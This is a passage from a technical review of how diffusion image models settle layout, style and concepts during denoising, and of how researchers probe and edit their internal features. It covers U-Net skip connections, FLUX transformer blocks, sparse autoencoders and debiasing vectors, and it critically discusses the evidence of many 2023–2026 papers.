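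An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A mask that covers the whole picture scores 0.26 on any object that fills 26% of it. A centred mask half as wide and half as high as the picture also scores 0.26 on an object of the same size that is off-centre by 18% of the picture's width and 18% of its height. The prompt makes guessing easier too, since "palm trees in the background" suggests where the trees will be. Tinaz's team gives no score for a centred mask or for one guessed from the prompt, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of the layout the network has determined.

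Some evidence favours their reading. The pass with the empty prompt also gave rough masks at the first step, though less accurate ones. The activations in that pass depend only on the starting noise, so they can't contain information from the prompt. But the nouns to look for still came from the prompt, and some features respond to a fixed edge or corner in every picture. If the labelling process had named a top-edge feature "sky", that feature's mask would only reflect where sky usually appears. A stricter test would generate several pictures from each prompt and check whether each predicted mask fits its own picture better than the others.

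The team tested when the layout can still change by trying to move an object into one quadrant of the image. They added the object's feature vectors to the bottleneck inside that quadrant and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature vector at every position. They made these changes during the early (t from 1.0 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) or late (0.2 to 0) part of denoising.

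| Stage | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edits that raised the CLIP score | Average rise in CLIP score | LPIPS change from style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance on the quadrant test is 25%, so moving objects clearly worked only in the early stage. In the middle stage, the edits distorted the picture or altered what was already in the quadrant. One edit turned a teacup into a book but left the large book where it was.

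The comparison isn't quite even, because the team moved objects with a strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. Part of the drop from 80% to 35% may therefore come from a weaker intervention. The late stage also has half as many steps as each of the others. Testing several strengths at every stage would separate these effects from timing. The test covered ten common objects, including a bee, a book and a dog.

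The evidence on style is thinner, coming from 1,000 prompts but only three concepts (cartoon, painting, and sea and sand), the last of which is arguably a subject rather than a style. Any rise in CLIP similarity to the concept counted as a success, so an edit with no real effect could succeed about half the time, and the team reports no random-vector control. The paper's text also swaps the early and late success rates given in its table.

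Judging by the average rise and the example pictures, the middle stage is still the best time to change style. Early changes altered the composition without producing the requested style, and late ones altered only minor textures. Part of the difference may come from how the team chose the features. They picked the three concepts at the middle step, then looked for features with similar names at the other two.

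### When the clean-image estimate shows a concept

Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, decoded the clean-image estimate at every denoising step in newer transformer models and measured its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The similarity rose steeply and then levelled off. The sharpest bend in the curve came 11% of the way through denoising for SD3.5-Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates showed the main layout.

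This bend shows only when the estimate stops becoming more like the prompt as a whole. Yu and Lu describe it as the point where the model fixes the layout, but CLIP is weak on counts and positions, and the curve can't show whether a change at a later step would still move an object.

Two other 2026 papers point to similar times. According to *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the layout becomes stable in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and two versions of SD3.5 within the first 20 to 30% of the run. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) shows example runs of SD3.5-Medium in which the early steps settle composition and object identity, and later steps mostly refine texture and colour. Both papers rely on visual inspection of images or feature maps, so they support the general order better than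 any exact step.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, distinguished when an outcome is fixed from when a judge can detect it. To find when outcomes are fixed in SD3.5-Medium, they generated images in groups of six with a 10-step stochastic sampler, varying only the noise added at one chosen step within each group. An object detector then checked whether each finished image had, for example, the right number of objects. Across 40 groups, changing the noise at one of the first two steps changed the detector's result far more often than changing it at one of steps 4 to 7.

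To test how well the outcome can be read early, they switched to a deterministic sampler with 40 steps and decoded the clean-image estimate at step 8. They took pairs of runs in which one finished picture was right and the other wrong, and used several judges to pick the better run from these estimates, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Keystone's judge is a general image-and-text model that answers specific questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas. VQAScore uses a similar model to assess whether the picture shows the prompt, and ImageReward is a model trained on finished pictures to predict what people prefer.

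| Judge | Counting, step 8 | Counting, finished | Position, step 8 | Position, finished | Colours, step 8 | Colours, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 86% | 93% | 87% | 97% | 62% | 68% |
| VQAScore | 74% | 82% | 57% | 79% | 56% | 64% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 72% | 57% | 66% | 52% | 63% |

The number of objects is already visible at step 8, since Keystone's judge detects it in the previews. ImageReward misses it in the same previews, so a researcher using ImageReward alone would wrongly conclude that it isn't visible. The colour scores are low even for finished pictures, so this test can't show when colour becomes visible.

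The best time to start an edit depends on what it should preserve. *TRACE* (2026), a method for changing a picture's style, starts at an intermediate noise level of 0.7. Starting earlier risks changing the objects, and starting much later limits how much the style can change.

### Why the model settles large differences first

A small calculation explains much of this order. Suppose that only two clean images are possible, each consisting of a single number, μ or −μ, and that both are equally likely. Dividing the noisy image by √α_t gives

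x = ±μ + σ · n

where n is Gaussian noise and σ is the noise-to-signal ratio r. The bell curves around the two points make μ more likely than −μ by a factor of exp(2μx/σ²). The ideal clean-image estimate is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

P = μ · tanh(μx / σ²)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 when its input is 0. The table uses μ = 1. Its last column gives the chance that two clones end at the same point under a random sampler, averaged over the values of x that occur at each noise level.

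| σ | Estimate at x = 0.5 | Clones that end at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 97% |

At σ = 5, the estimate is almost exactly halfway between the two images and gives almost no information about the outcome. At σ = 0.5, the same x gives an estimate close to 1.

The DDIM step shows what changes in between. In these units, it is

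x_new = x − (σ − σ_new) · (x − P) / σ

Near the middle, P is about (μ²/σ²) · x. When σ is above μ, P is closer to zero than x is, so the step pulls x towards the middle. For example, a step from σ = 5 to σ = 4 moves x from 0.1 to 0.08. When σ is below μ, P is further out than x, so the step pushes x towards one of the two points, and a step from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.4 moves x from 0.1 to 0.16. The run therefore starts to settle on one side once σ falls below μ. It settles gradually, since 22% of clone pairs still disagree at σ = μ.

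For real images, μ is a vector equal to half the difference between two possible images, and its length ‖μ‖ sets the noise level of the split. Suppose that two backgrounds differ by 0.2 in each of 10,000 pixel values. Then ‖μ‖ = 0.1 · √10,000 = 10. A small detail that differs by 1 in each of 16 values has ‖μ‖ = 0.5 · √16 = 2. The model fixes the background at a noise-to-signal ratio of around 10 and the detail at around 2, although the detail has five times the contrast. The noise level depends on size as well as contrast, which is why doubling a picture's width and height shifts Choi's boundaries.

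Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same two-point example with a random sampler. They found that the middle becomes unstable when √α_t reaches √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64, which corresponds to σ = 1.19 instead of 1. The figures differ because the random sampler follows a different equation and because Raya and Ambrogioni don't divide the noisy image by √α_t. The exact tipping point therefore depends partly on convention, but both figures lie within the range where clones begin to agree.

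### Looking for the split in trained models

If nothing important happens before the first split, a model should be able to skip the steps that precede it. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models of digits, faces and other small images by starting generation at progressively later steps, still from ordinary Gaussian noise. The FID stayed roughly constant at first, then worsened sharply beyond a certain starting step. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is indirect. It shows that noisy images at the skipped steps are close enough to Gaussian noise to be replaced by it, but it doesn't show which concept splits first.

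They also looked for splits between pairs of generated pictures, which came much later than the sharp change in FID. A trained model therefore has many splits at different times. Starting generation just before the first split saved steps. On 64×64 faces, they started at step 400 of 1,000, with noise that had the same mean and covariance as noisy training pictures. For runs of 10 random steps, this improved the FID from 36.7 to 23.8.

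**Predicting the time from the data.** Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derived a prediction that needs no trained model. For a dataset with two very different classes, the class should be fixed at around α_t = 1/Λ, where Λ is the variance along the dataset's first principal component. In the two-point example, Λ is ‖μ‖², so this gives almost the same time as σ = ‖μ‖ when Λ is large.

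| Source of the two classes | Numbers per picture | Λ | Predicted noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16×16 | 768 | 3.05 | 1.4 |
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 7.66 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 4.0 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 12,288 | 60.52 | 7.7 |

Both ImageNet rows use pandas and seashores. Doubling the width and height multiplied Λ by almost exactly four, as expected from the calculation above.

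The team then trained a U-Net on each dataset and ran the cloning test, using a classifier to label the finished pictures. Agreement between clones rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted time on all five datasets, and the curves had similar shapes. This strongly supports the theory in a simple setting. Every dataset had only two classes, and the prediction assumes that one principal component separates them. Λ can't be calculated this way for a text-to-image model, which has no such list of classes.

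The theory also predicts a later collapse, when the run heads for one particular training picture. This happens if the denoiser learns the training set exactly. Practical models mostly avoid it by learning a smoother function, and Biroli's team had to train on as few as 200 pictures to see it clearly. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds commitment followed by collapse in models of discrete data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts that, in models that generate two linked kinds of data, the link splits the commitment into two separate times.

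**Details that outlast the class.** Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, found that real pictures follow the order from large features to small ones less neatly than the two-point theory suggests. They added noise to 10,000 ImageNet pictures and denoised them with a model that receives no class label. They then ran each original and its new version through an image classifier, ConvNeXt, and compared the activations at every layer.

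With a little noise, only the early layers changed, and these respond to local features such as edges. At about half the full noising time, the similarity of the final class scores dropped sharply. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar. In one example, a dog became a jaguar but kept its paws and ears. In another, a sofa's armrests took their shape from a car's headlights.

Sclocchi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a class produces large parts, which produce smaller ones, and the same small part can belong to several classes. The class depends on many parts fitting together, so it changes suddenly when the noise destroys too many of them. The chance of recovering any one small part falls smoothly as the noise increases. A model with two separate clusters of pictures can't produce this behaviour.

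The result fits Choi's stages better than it may seem, because the early layers of a classifier also respond to colour, and overall colour survived in Choi's coarse stage. "Low-level" and "small" are different properties, so a test of timing should specify which it measures.

The step at which the class changes also depends on how it is measured. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses CLIP vectors instead of a classifier and places the change at 60 to 70% of the full noising time. Near that point, changes in distant parts of the picture become strongly correlated, as they would if the whole subject were changing at once.

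**Critical windows.** Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved when such a change has to happen. Their theory treats the data as a mixture of many groups. To generate a brown cat, for example, the model first has to choose cats over other subjects and then choose the colour. If the software adds noise to a brown cat and denoises it, there is a range of noise levels at which the result is some kind of cat, but not necessarily a brown one. For Gaussian groups of equal spread, the main terms are

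lowest noise ≈ largest distance between brown cats and other cats

highest noise ≈ smallest distance between cats and everything else

The distances are between the centres of the groups, and the noise is again relative to the signal. The proof adds safety margins at both ends of the noise range. In one of the paper's simulations, four groups lie on a line at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Based on the distances alone, a point from the first group should return to one of the two groups on its side at noise levels from 200 to 29,800. With an error setting of 0.1, the theorem covers only noise levels from about 2,000 to 3,800.

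*Blink of an eye* (2025) extends this theory to other generative models, including ones that produce text. For two Gaussian groups, the width of the window on a logarithmic time scale doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

These proofs assume a perfect denoiser and clearly separated groups. Li and Chen point out that many visual properties don't form such groups. Turning an orange car red or yellow should take less noise than turning it purple, so colour has no single window.

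Li and Chen also ran two noise-and-denoise tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using CLIP to label the pictures. The first used 250 pictures of cars and 500 steps, and the second used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and 100 steps. The noise ratios below assume Stable Diffusion's usual schedule.

| Feature | Steps where agreement with the original fell most | Noise-to-signal ratio | Fall in agreement |
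|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the car | 480 to 490 of 500 | 12 to 13 | 25% |
| Size of the car | 470 to 490 of 500 | 10 to 13 | 15% |
| Colour intensity of the car | 450 to 470 of 500 | 8 to 10 | Substantial, but less sharp |
| Apparent gender of the technician | 80 to 84 of 100 | 5 to 6 | From over 80% to about 50% |

If a feature survives more noise, the model settles it earlier in generation, so in these pictures it settled background and size before colour. The order is more reliable than the exact steps. CLIP had to choose between three rough labels for each feature of the cars, and the prompt already asked for a brightly coloured car against a black and white background. The gender result is the most useful for image editing because it points to a short interval in which a change could affect gender. But it comes from one profession and one prompt, and the test didn't include such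 a change.

Li and Chen expected noise-and-denoise tests to show changes at lower noise than cloning, because adding noise could alter a feature. But the two tests should agree on average if the denoiser is perfect, as their theory assumes, and the sampler is random, because each test compares two independent draws from all the pictures that could have led to the same x_t. A consistent difference between the tests would therefore point to errors in the denoiser or the sampler.

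### Reading the quality of a driving plan after one step

Reading a model's activations early in denoising can save computation when the model produces many candidates and only one is needed. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* on three systems that plan a car's path by denoising. For each traffic scene, the planner started 16 candidate paths from different noise. Linear probes used the activations after the first run of the denoiser to predict which finished path would be best.

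The team subtracted each scene's average from both the activations and the quality scores, so the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising an easy scene. This is similar to Ghorbani's control for prompts. For the planner Alpamayo, quality means the average distance in metres from the real driver's path.

| How the path was chosen | Error with one camera | Error with four cameras |
|---|---|---|
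| At random | 3.76 | 1.98 |
| Linear probe on the starting noise | 3.79 | 2.09 |
| Neural network on the starting noise | 3.26 | 1.73 |
| Linear probe after the first denoiser run | 3.09 | 1.72 |
| Path with the best clean estimate after the first run | 3.41 | 1.45 |
| Best finished path | 1.67 | 0.68 |

The linear probe reduced the error by 17.8% with one camera and 13.4% with four. Shuffling the training labels within each scene made the chosen paths worse than random ones, so the gain depends on a real link between the activations and the outcome.

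The rows for the starting noise show that what can be read from it depends on the probe. A linear probe found nothing useful in the noise, but a neural network did. Alpamayo's sampler is deterministic, so the noise and the scene already determine the path. The first denoiser run mainly makes that information easier to read.

The row for the clean estimate uses the true error of each early estimate, which a real planner wouldn't know. Even so, the probe did better with one camera and on the other two planners. With four cameras, the early estimate did better. Activations can therefore be more informative about the outcome than the current clean estimate, but not in every setting.

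Waiting until the last step to choose a path didn't help Alpamayo. It made no detectable difference with one camera, and choosing early was better with four. Waiting did help ReCogDrive-IL, a planner that adds fresh noise at each step, where it raised the gain over a random choice from 1.03 to 1.39 points on a 100-point driving score. Without the added noise, waiting raised the gain only from 1.93 to 2.00. That smaller increase is what one would expect if later noise can still change the outcome, but removing the noise also changed the candidate paths.

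Choosing a path early took 25 runs of Alpamayo's denoiser instead of 160. The probes were much better at avoiding bad paths than at ranking all of them. On Alpamayo, they put 65% of pairs in the right order with one camera and 59% with four. On ReCogDrive-IL, they ordered only 49% correctly, although the paths they chose were still better than average. Pair accuracy counts every pair equally, whether the two paths are nearly identical or far apart in quality, so it can fail to show a probe's ability to spot clearly bad paths.

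## Working with skip connections and with transformers that have no bottleneck

Editing at the bottleneck works only if that layer strongly influences the image. In a U-Net, skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, and most recent image models use transformers that have no bottleneck. In either case, a researcher first has to find out which layers of the specific model strongly influence the image.

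### How skip connections weaken an edit

At each decoder stage, the U-Net joins the features u coming up from the bottleneck with the skip features s from the encoder. The next convolution takes weighted sums of both:

result = W_u · u + W_s · s

An edit at the bottleneck changes the input u, but the skip-connection input s still describes the original picture. Suppose a head faces left when a weighted sum of u and s is positive, with weights of 0.3 for u and 0.7 for s. If both inputs are 1 and an edit changes u to −1, the sum is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, so the head still faces left. Tinaz and colleagues noted this kind of leakage in Stable Diffusion.

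The encoder recomputes its activations from the new noisy image at each step, so only the part of the edit that reached that image carries over. The skip connections then carry that part too, so repeating a shift can overcome the leak. *CASL*, for example, adds its shift at about 50 steps in the first half of the run.

### What the skip connections carry in Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion 2 has 12 skip connections, three at each of four resolutions. To test what they do, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, generated picture A from one prompt and saved its skip features at every step. They then generated picture B from another prompt and the same starting noise, replacing some of its features with the saved ones.

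| Features taken from A | Grid | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 8×8 | Almost none |
| Skips nearest the bottleneck | 8×8 | Small |
| Skips from the third encoder block | 16×16 | B takes on A's layout but keeps its own colours and textures |
| Next group | 32×32 | Random distortions |
| Shallowest group | 64×64 | Looks like a blend of the two pictures' pixels |

When A was an elephant and B was a zebra, the third encoder block's skips produced an elephant's outline in A's savannah, with B's stripes and colour scheme. Most of the effect came from two of the three skips. The deeper one alone transferred only the structure of the foreground, and the shallower one alone changed very little, but together they set the layout of the whole picture. Testing one skip at a time would have missed the shallower one's role.

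Swapping the two skips may change more partly because they contain 655,360 numbers, eight times as many as the bottleneck. Size can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the 32×32 skips, which are larger still, only distorted the picture. The evidence for these roles is example pictures.

SkipInject edits a picture by regenerating it with a new prompt while injecting the features that two skip connections carried for the original. On one set of generated pictures, injecting both skips at every step gave an LPIPS distance of 0.29 from the original and a CLIP similarity of 0.278 to the new text. Injecting only the deeper one gave 0.42 and 0.289, so the edits followed the text slightly better but preserved less of the original.

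The skip connections used in the first half of denoising determined the foreground, and those used in the second half determined the background. Li and Chen's noise tests suggest that the background is set earlier, but replacing whole feature maps is a much stronger intervention than drawing new noise.

### Does any single layer determine the picture?

In the essay *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf made similar swaps and found no single layer that determined the whole image. Schaerf calls this synthesis in a broad sense, as opposed to the strict synthesis of a GAN.

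According to the essay, the most important layers are in the late encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, the bottleneck and early decoder for SDXL, and the decoder for Kandinsky, another text-to-image model. The SkipInject supplement instead groups Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1.5 and XL, reporting that all three, unlike version 2, rely on the bottleneck for the foreground and the second-deepest group of skips for the background. Both accounts come from looking at images, so the finding that layers have different roles is more certain than the exact location of each role.

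Schaerf also treats the varying locations as evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on similar representations. This is weak evidence, since two models could represent images similarly at different depths.

### Why bottleneck edits still work on faces

The evidence from face models conflicts with this. Kwon's shifts added smiles, and Haas's bottleneck swap exchanged the people in two pictures. Several differences between the models could explain why the results disagree.

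The photographs in face datasets are aligned, so skip features from one face roughly fit another, and there is little layout to change. A face also fills most of the 8×8 bottleneck grid. In an open-ended scene, an object a quarter as wide and high as the picture covers only four positions in the bottleneck but 16 in the third encoder block.

The face models also work on pixels. In a latent model, the autoencoder handles the finest detail, which may let the U-Net's skips carry more content. Finally, the face models have no prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the decoder's cross-attention reintroduces the original prompt after the bottleneck, and guidance amplifies its effect.

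These differences can't fully explain why the bottleneck matters more in some models than in others. It matters much more in Stable Diffusion 1.4 than in 2, although both are latent models with open-ended training data, text prompts and nearly the same architecture. Schaerf and colleagues suspect that the text encoder, which changed between the versions, is the cause, but they didn't test this. Running the same swap on a latent face model without prompts, and on a text-to-image model that works on pixels, would help separate the causes.

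Two results on SDXL's bottleneck seem to conflict. Surkov's team found only subtle effects when they switched off the bottleneck's transformer block in SDXL Turbo, while the SkipInject swap changed the foreground's structure in SDXL. But switching off the block removes only what that block adds, whereas the swap also replaces everything that earlier blocks have passed to the bottleneck.

### What replaces the bottleneck in a transformer

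A diffusion transformer cuts the noisy latent into patches and turns each patch into a fixed-length vector called a token. FLUX.1 represents a 1024×1024 picture as 4,096 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each and keeps this size through all 57 blocks. Each block adds an update to these tokens, which make up the residual stream.

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) describes the two kinds of block in FLUX.1. In the first 19, called double-stream blocks, image and text tokens have separate streams and weights but share one attention operation, so the text tokens attend to the image as well as the image to the text. The representation of the prompt therefore changes from block to block, whereas a U-Net's cross-attention uses fixed text vectors. The other 38 blocks are single-stream and process all the tokens together with shared weights. A further vector summarises the whole prompt and,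 combined with the step number, scales and shifts the features in every block.

FLUX.1 has no long skip connections, so later blocks receive only the stream and this summary vector. If a researcher replaces both with those of a second picture, after the same block at every step, and the two runs share their starting noise, the result is exactly the second picture. The essay's finding that FLUX also divides the work between layers can therefore apply only to partial replacements, such as the image tokens alone or one block's update. Changing only the image tokens also leaks the original prompt, because later blocks still receive it through the text tokens.

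### The blocks that matter most in FLUX

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, measured the importance of each block in FLUX.1-dev. They generated 64 pictures from different prompts, then generated them again with one block bypassed, so that its input passed through unchanged. They compared each pair of pictures using DINOv2 features:

vitality of a block = 1 − average similarity with and without it

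The ten most vital blocks were 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56, spread from the first block to the last. Bypassing block 0 produced pure noise, bypassing block 18 changed the structure of the picture and the identity of its subject, and bypassing block 56 changed the textures. Bypassing block 5 or 52 made little difference. With either CLIP or LPIPS as the similarity measure instead, eight of the ten vital blocks were the same. In Stable Diffusion 3, the vital blocks were 0, 7, 8 and 9.

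To edit a picture, the team generates the original and the edited version in parallel and copies the original's image features into the attention layers of the vital blocks. They tested this on 3,200 edits of photographs using three CLIP-based scores, one of which compares the change in the picture with the change in the text.

| Blocks that receive the original's features | Match to new text | Similarity to original | Change in the right direction |
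|---|---|---|---|
| Vital blocks | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| The same number of other blocks | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All blocks | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Copying into every block reproduced the original picture, and the new text had no effect. The second row is a control, and it shows that the choice of blocks matters, not just their number. But the team could drop up to 80% of the vital blocks from the set before the edits got noticeably worse, so a block that is essential for generating a picture may not be needed to preserve one. The method also works poorly for changing a picture's style, moving an object or replacing a whole background, probably because it copies so much from the original.

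*StitchEdit* (2026), which builds on the transformer Qwen-Image-Edit, assumes that early layers set the layout and later ones render texture. This is compatible with *Stable Flow*, because important blocks can be spread through the network and still follow that order, as the effects of blocks 18 and 56 suggest.

### Reading concept maps from attention outputs

A natural way to locate a concept in a picture is to look at how strongly each image token and the concept's word attend to each other. In FLUX this works only for words in the prompt, and adding a word changes the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, avoid this by adding tokens that can read from the image but can't affect it:

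1. Choose some concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and turn each into a token with the model's text encoder.
2. In each double-stream block, process these tokens with the weights for text. Let them attend to the image tokens and to each other, but don't let the image or prompt tokens attend to them.
3. Take the dot product of each image token's attention output with each concept's output, and apply a softmax over the concepts.
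4. Average the resulting maps over the last ten double-stream blocks.

The team tested the maps on 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They added noise up to step 500 of 1,000, ran the denoiser, and scored the maps by mean intersection over union.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 |
| Attention maps from DINO, an image encoder | 69.4 |
| Cross-attention in SDXL | 64.6 |
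| Raw attention between text and image in FLUX | 59.9 |
| Value vectors in FLUX instead of attention outputs | 29.7 |

Attention outputs give clearly better maps than raw attention in the same model. On photographs with several kinds of object, ConceptAttention scored 51.4 and raw attention 27.0. ConceptAttention's lead over DINO is much less certain, because the team chose the noise level using the same benchmark and gave their method information about what each photograph showed, which DINO's maps can't use. Later blocks gave better maps than earlier ones, and moderate noise worked better than almost none, as it did for many of the probes on U-Nets.

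The team didn't test whether changing these activations moves the objects in a picture.

### Sparse autoencoders that take account of the step

The activations of a transformer block vary with the noise level, which makes it harder for one sparse autoencoder to cover the whole run. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, therefore rescale each activation x according to the step t:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

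A small network computes the scale and shift, starting from the weights that the transformer uses to compute them. Each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α has its own autoencoder, trained on 80,000 pairs of prompts and pictures. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens raised the cosine similarity between new activations and their reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.962. Adding the step raised it only to 0.964 but cut the mean squared error by about a fifth.

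Some of the features responded to "near", "far" or "shadow", and others to parts of objects, such as an eagle's beak. The dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%. If that means 5% are active at once, each token uses about 3,700 features, while the autoencoders Surkov's team compared use 5 to 20. Using so many makes accurate reconstruction much easier, but a person could hardly inspect them all.

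Replacing a block's activations with their reconstructions raised the FID by 3.19 at block 4, 1.62 at block 10, 0.34 at block 27 and 0.04 at block 28. Huang and colleagues conclude that deeper blocks contain richer concepts and recommend block 27. But an error at block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, which could explain the pattern even if the concepts are no richer in deeper blocks. The increase was also smaller at block 28 than at block 27, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder at block 27 raised the FID by only 0.04. On SDXL and FLUX, the version with the step did slightly less damage than the ordinary one.

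### Editing directions in FLUX and other transformers

Konovalova and colleagues look for concept directions in FLUX.1's text tokens. They run the model on about 20 pairs of prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and average the differences between the paired prompts' text tokens after each chosen double-stream block. Adding the resulting directions during generation strengthens the concept, and subtracting them suppresses it. They also shift the vector that summarises the prompt, because it would otherwise keep supplying the original concept.

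They edit the stream after the block instead of the block's update, because the value entering the block can also carry part of the concept. Suppose that value is 2 without the concept and 5 with it, and the block adds 1 and 3 respectively. The finished values are then 2 + 1 = 3 and 5 + 3 = 8, so the edit should produce 8. Replacing only the update gives 2 + 3 = 5. Adding the difference between the finished values, 8 − 3 = 5, to the original 3 gives 8. This is exact for a single pair of prompts, but an average difference over many pairs is only an approximation for a new pair.

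A direction calculated at the first step worked about as well at later steps as directions calculated separately for each step. Directions from FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version that takes four steps, also worked in FLUX.1-dev with 28 steps. Park's directions in the noisy image were much less stable. One plausible reason is that the text tokens start from the same prompt at every step, while the noisy image keeps changing.

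*ELROND* adds a direction to the embedding of one word before the embedding reaches the denoiser, which avoids having to choose a layer. Two subjects in the same prompt can therefore receive different edits. The method works on SDXL and FLUX-schnell, but it collects gradients from 10,000 generated pictures for each concept.

For edits to image tokens, Xu and colleagues offer a useful way to set the strength. They measure the typical length R(t) of the tokens at the chosen block and step, then add a direction û of length 1 inside a mask:

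new token = old token + ρ · R(t) · û

A ρ of 0.15 thus adds a vector 15% as long as a typical token at every block and step. In one example, doubling ρ to 0.30 did not bring the target any closer to the requested appearance, but it nearly doubled the change outside the mask.

### A procedure for an unfamiliar architecture

These studies suggest a way to choose where to probe when nobody has mapped the model:

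1. List every route from the noisy input and the prompt to the output, including skip connections, separate text streams and summary vectors.
2. Generate about 64 pictures from varied prompts with fixed starting noise. Generate them again with different noise, to see how low the similarity falls between two unrelated versions.
3. Bypass one block at a time, and measure the change with at least two measures, such as DINOv2 similarity and LPIPS. For FLUX.1 at 15 steps, this takes 57 × 64 = 3,648 pictures, or about 55,000 runs of the denoiser.
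4. Generate pairs of pictures, O and E, from different prompts and the same noise. Insert one layer's activations from E into O at every step, and score layout, content and colour separately.
5. Test neighbouring layers together as well as alone.
6. Repeat the strongest swaps in only the early or only the late steps.
7. Train probes on the stream just after the most influential blocks, with a few unimportant blocks for comparison.

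The third and fourth steps answer different questions. Bypassing a block shows whether the model needs it, but later blocks then receive inputs unlike any they met in training. The noise that FLUX produces without block 0 reveals nothing about the concepts there. A swap uses activations from a real run, so it is better for finding out what a layer carries, although the mixture can still be unusual. A convenient score for a swap is

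share transferred = (similarity of result to E − similarity of O to E) / (1 − similarity of O to E)

If O and E have a similarity of 0.4 and the swap raises it to 0.7, the layer has transferred half of the difference.

The fifth step accounts for redundancy between blocks. If two blocks supply the same information, bypassing one may change nothing, even though bypassing both ruins the picture. If a concept is easiest to read in one of the comparison blocks from the last step, the researcher can read it there but should try to edit it at one of the influential blocks.

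## Using internal features to reduce bias and remove concepts

Researchers also use these directions and features to change what a model produces across many pictures, for example so that it no longer draws nearly every doctor as a man, or so that it stops drawing violent scenes. One convincing edit is weak evidence that this works, so researchers need to measure how often the bias or unwanted content appears over hundreds of pictures, and what else changed.

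### Adding a learned vector for gender or race

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, learn a bottleneck vector for a concept without labels or a second model. For "female", the method works like this:

1. Generate 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman".
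2. Add noise to them, and have the denoiser estimate the noise with the prompt "a photo of a person".
3. Add a vector c to the bottleneck, and adjust only c to reduce the error.

The shorter prompt leaves out the gender, so the vector c has to supply it. To balance a prompt, the software picks the male or the female vector with equal probability for each picture and adds it at every step.

The team tested this on 36 professions, with 150 pictures of each, and used CLIP to classify the people. Their score, the deviation ratio, is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone belongs to one group. For two groups, the larger group's share is (1 + ratio)/2, which is how the shares below were calculated. The competing method, UCE, edits the cross-attention weights separately for each profession.

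| Profession | Larger gender, original | With vectors | With UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 96% | 50% | 60% |
| Labourer | 100% | 56% | 55% |
| Nurse | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Construction worker | 100% | 90% | 53% |
| Average of 36 | 84% | 59% | 61% |

The averages are similar, but results vary widely between professions. The vectors come from the word "person" and have a fixed strength, which may be too weak for professions that the model associates very strongly with one gender. The decoder's cross-attention also reintroduces the profession after the bottleneck. For race, with three groups, the average deviation ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.23, about the same as UCE's 0.21. The pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 27.3 instead of 27.5.

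### Steering a whole batch towards a target share

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, set target gender shares for the whole batch, because choosing a gender for each picture in advance can force a change on a face that already looks strongly male or female. They train a linear classifier on the bottleneck activations at each step, average its predictions over about 100 pictures, and measure the distance L between that average and the target shares. They then adjust the activations to reduce L, much as Chen's team did to move objects.

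The batch target is gentler than ordinary classifier guidance. If the classifier gives a picture a probability p of being female, the push from the batch target is proportional to p(1 − p), while ordinary guidance towards "male" pushes in proportion to p.

| Probability of "female" | Relative push, batch target | Relative push, this picture must become male |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
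| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

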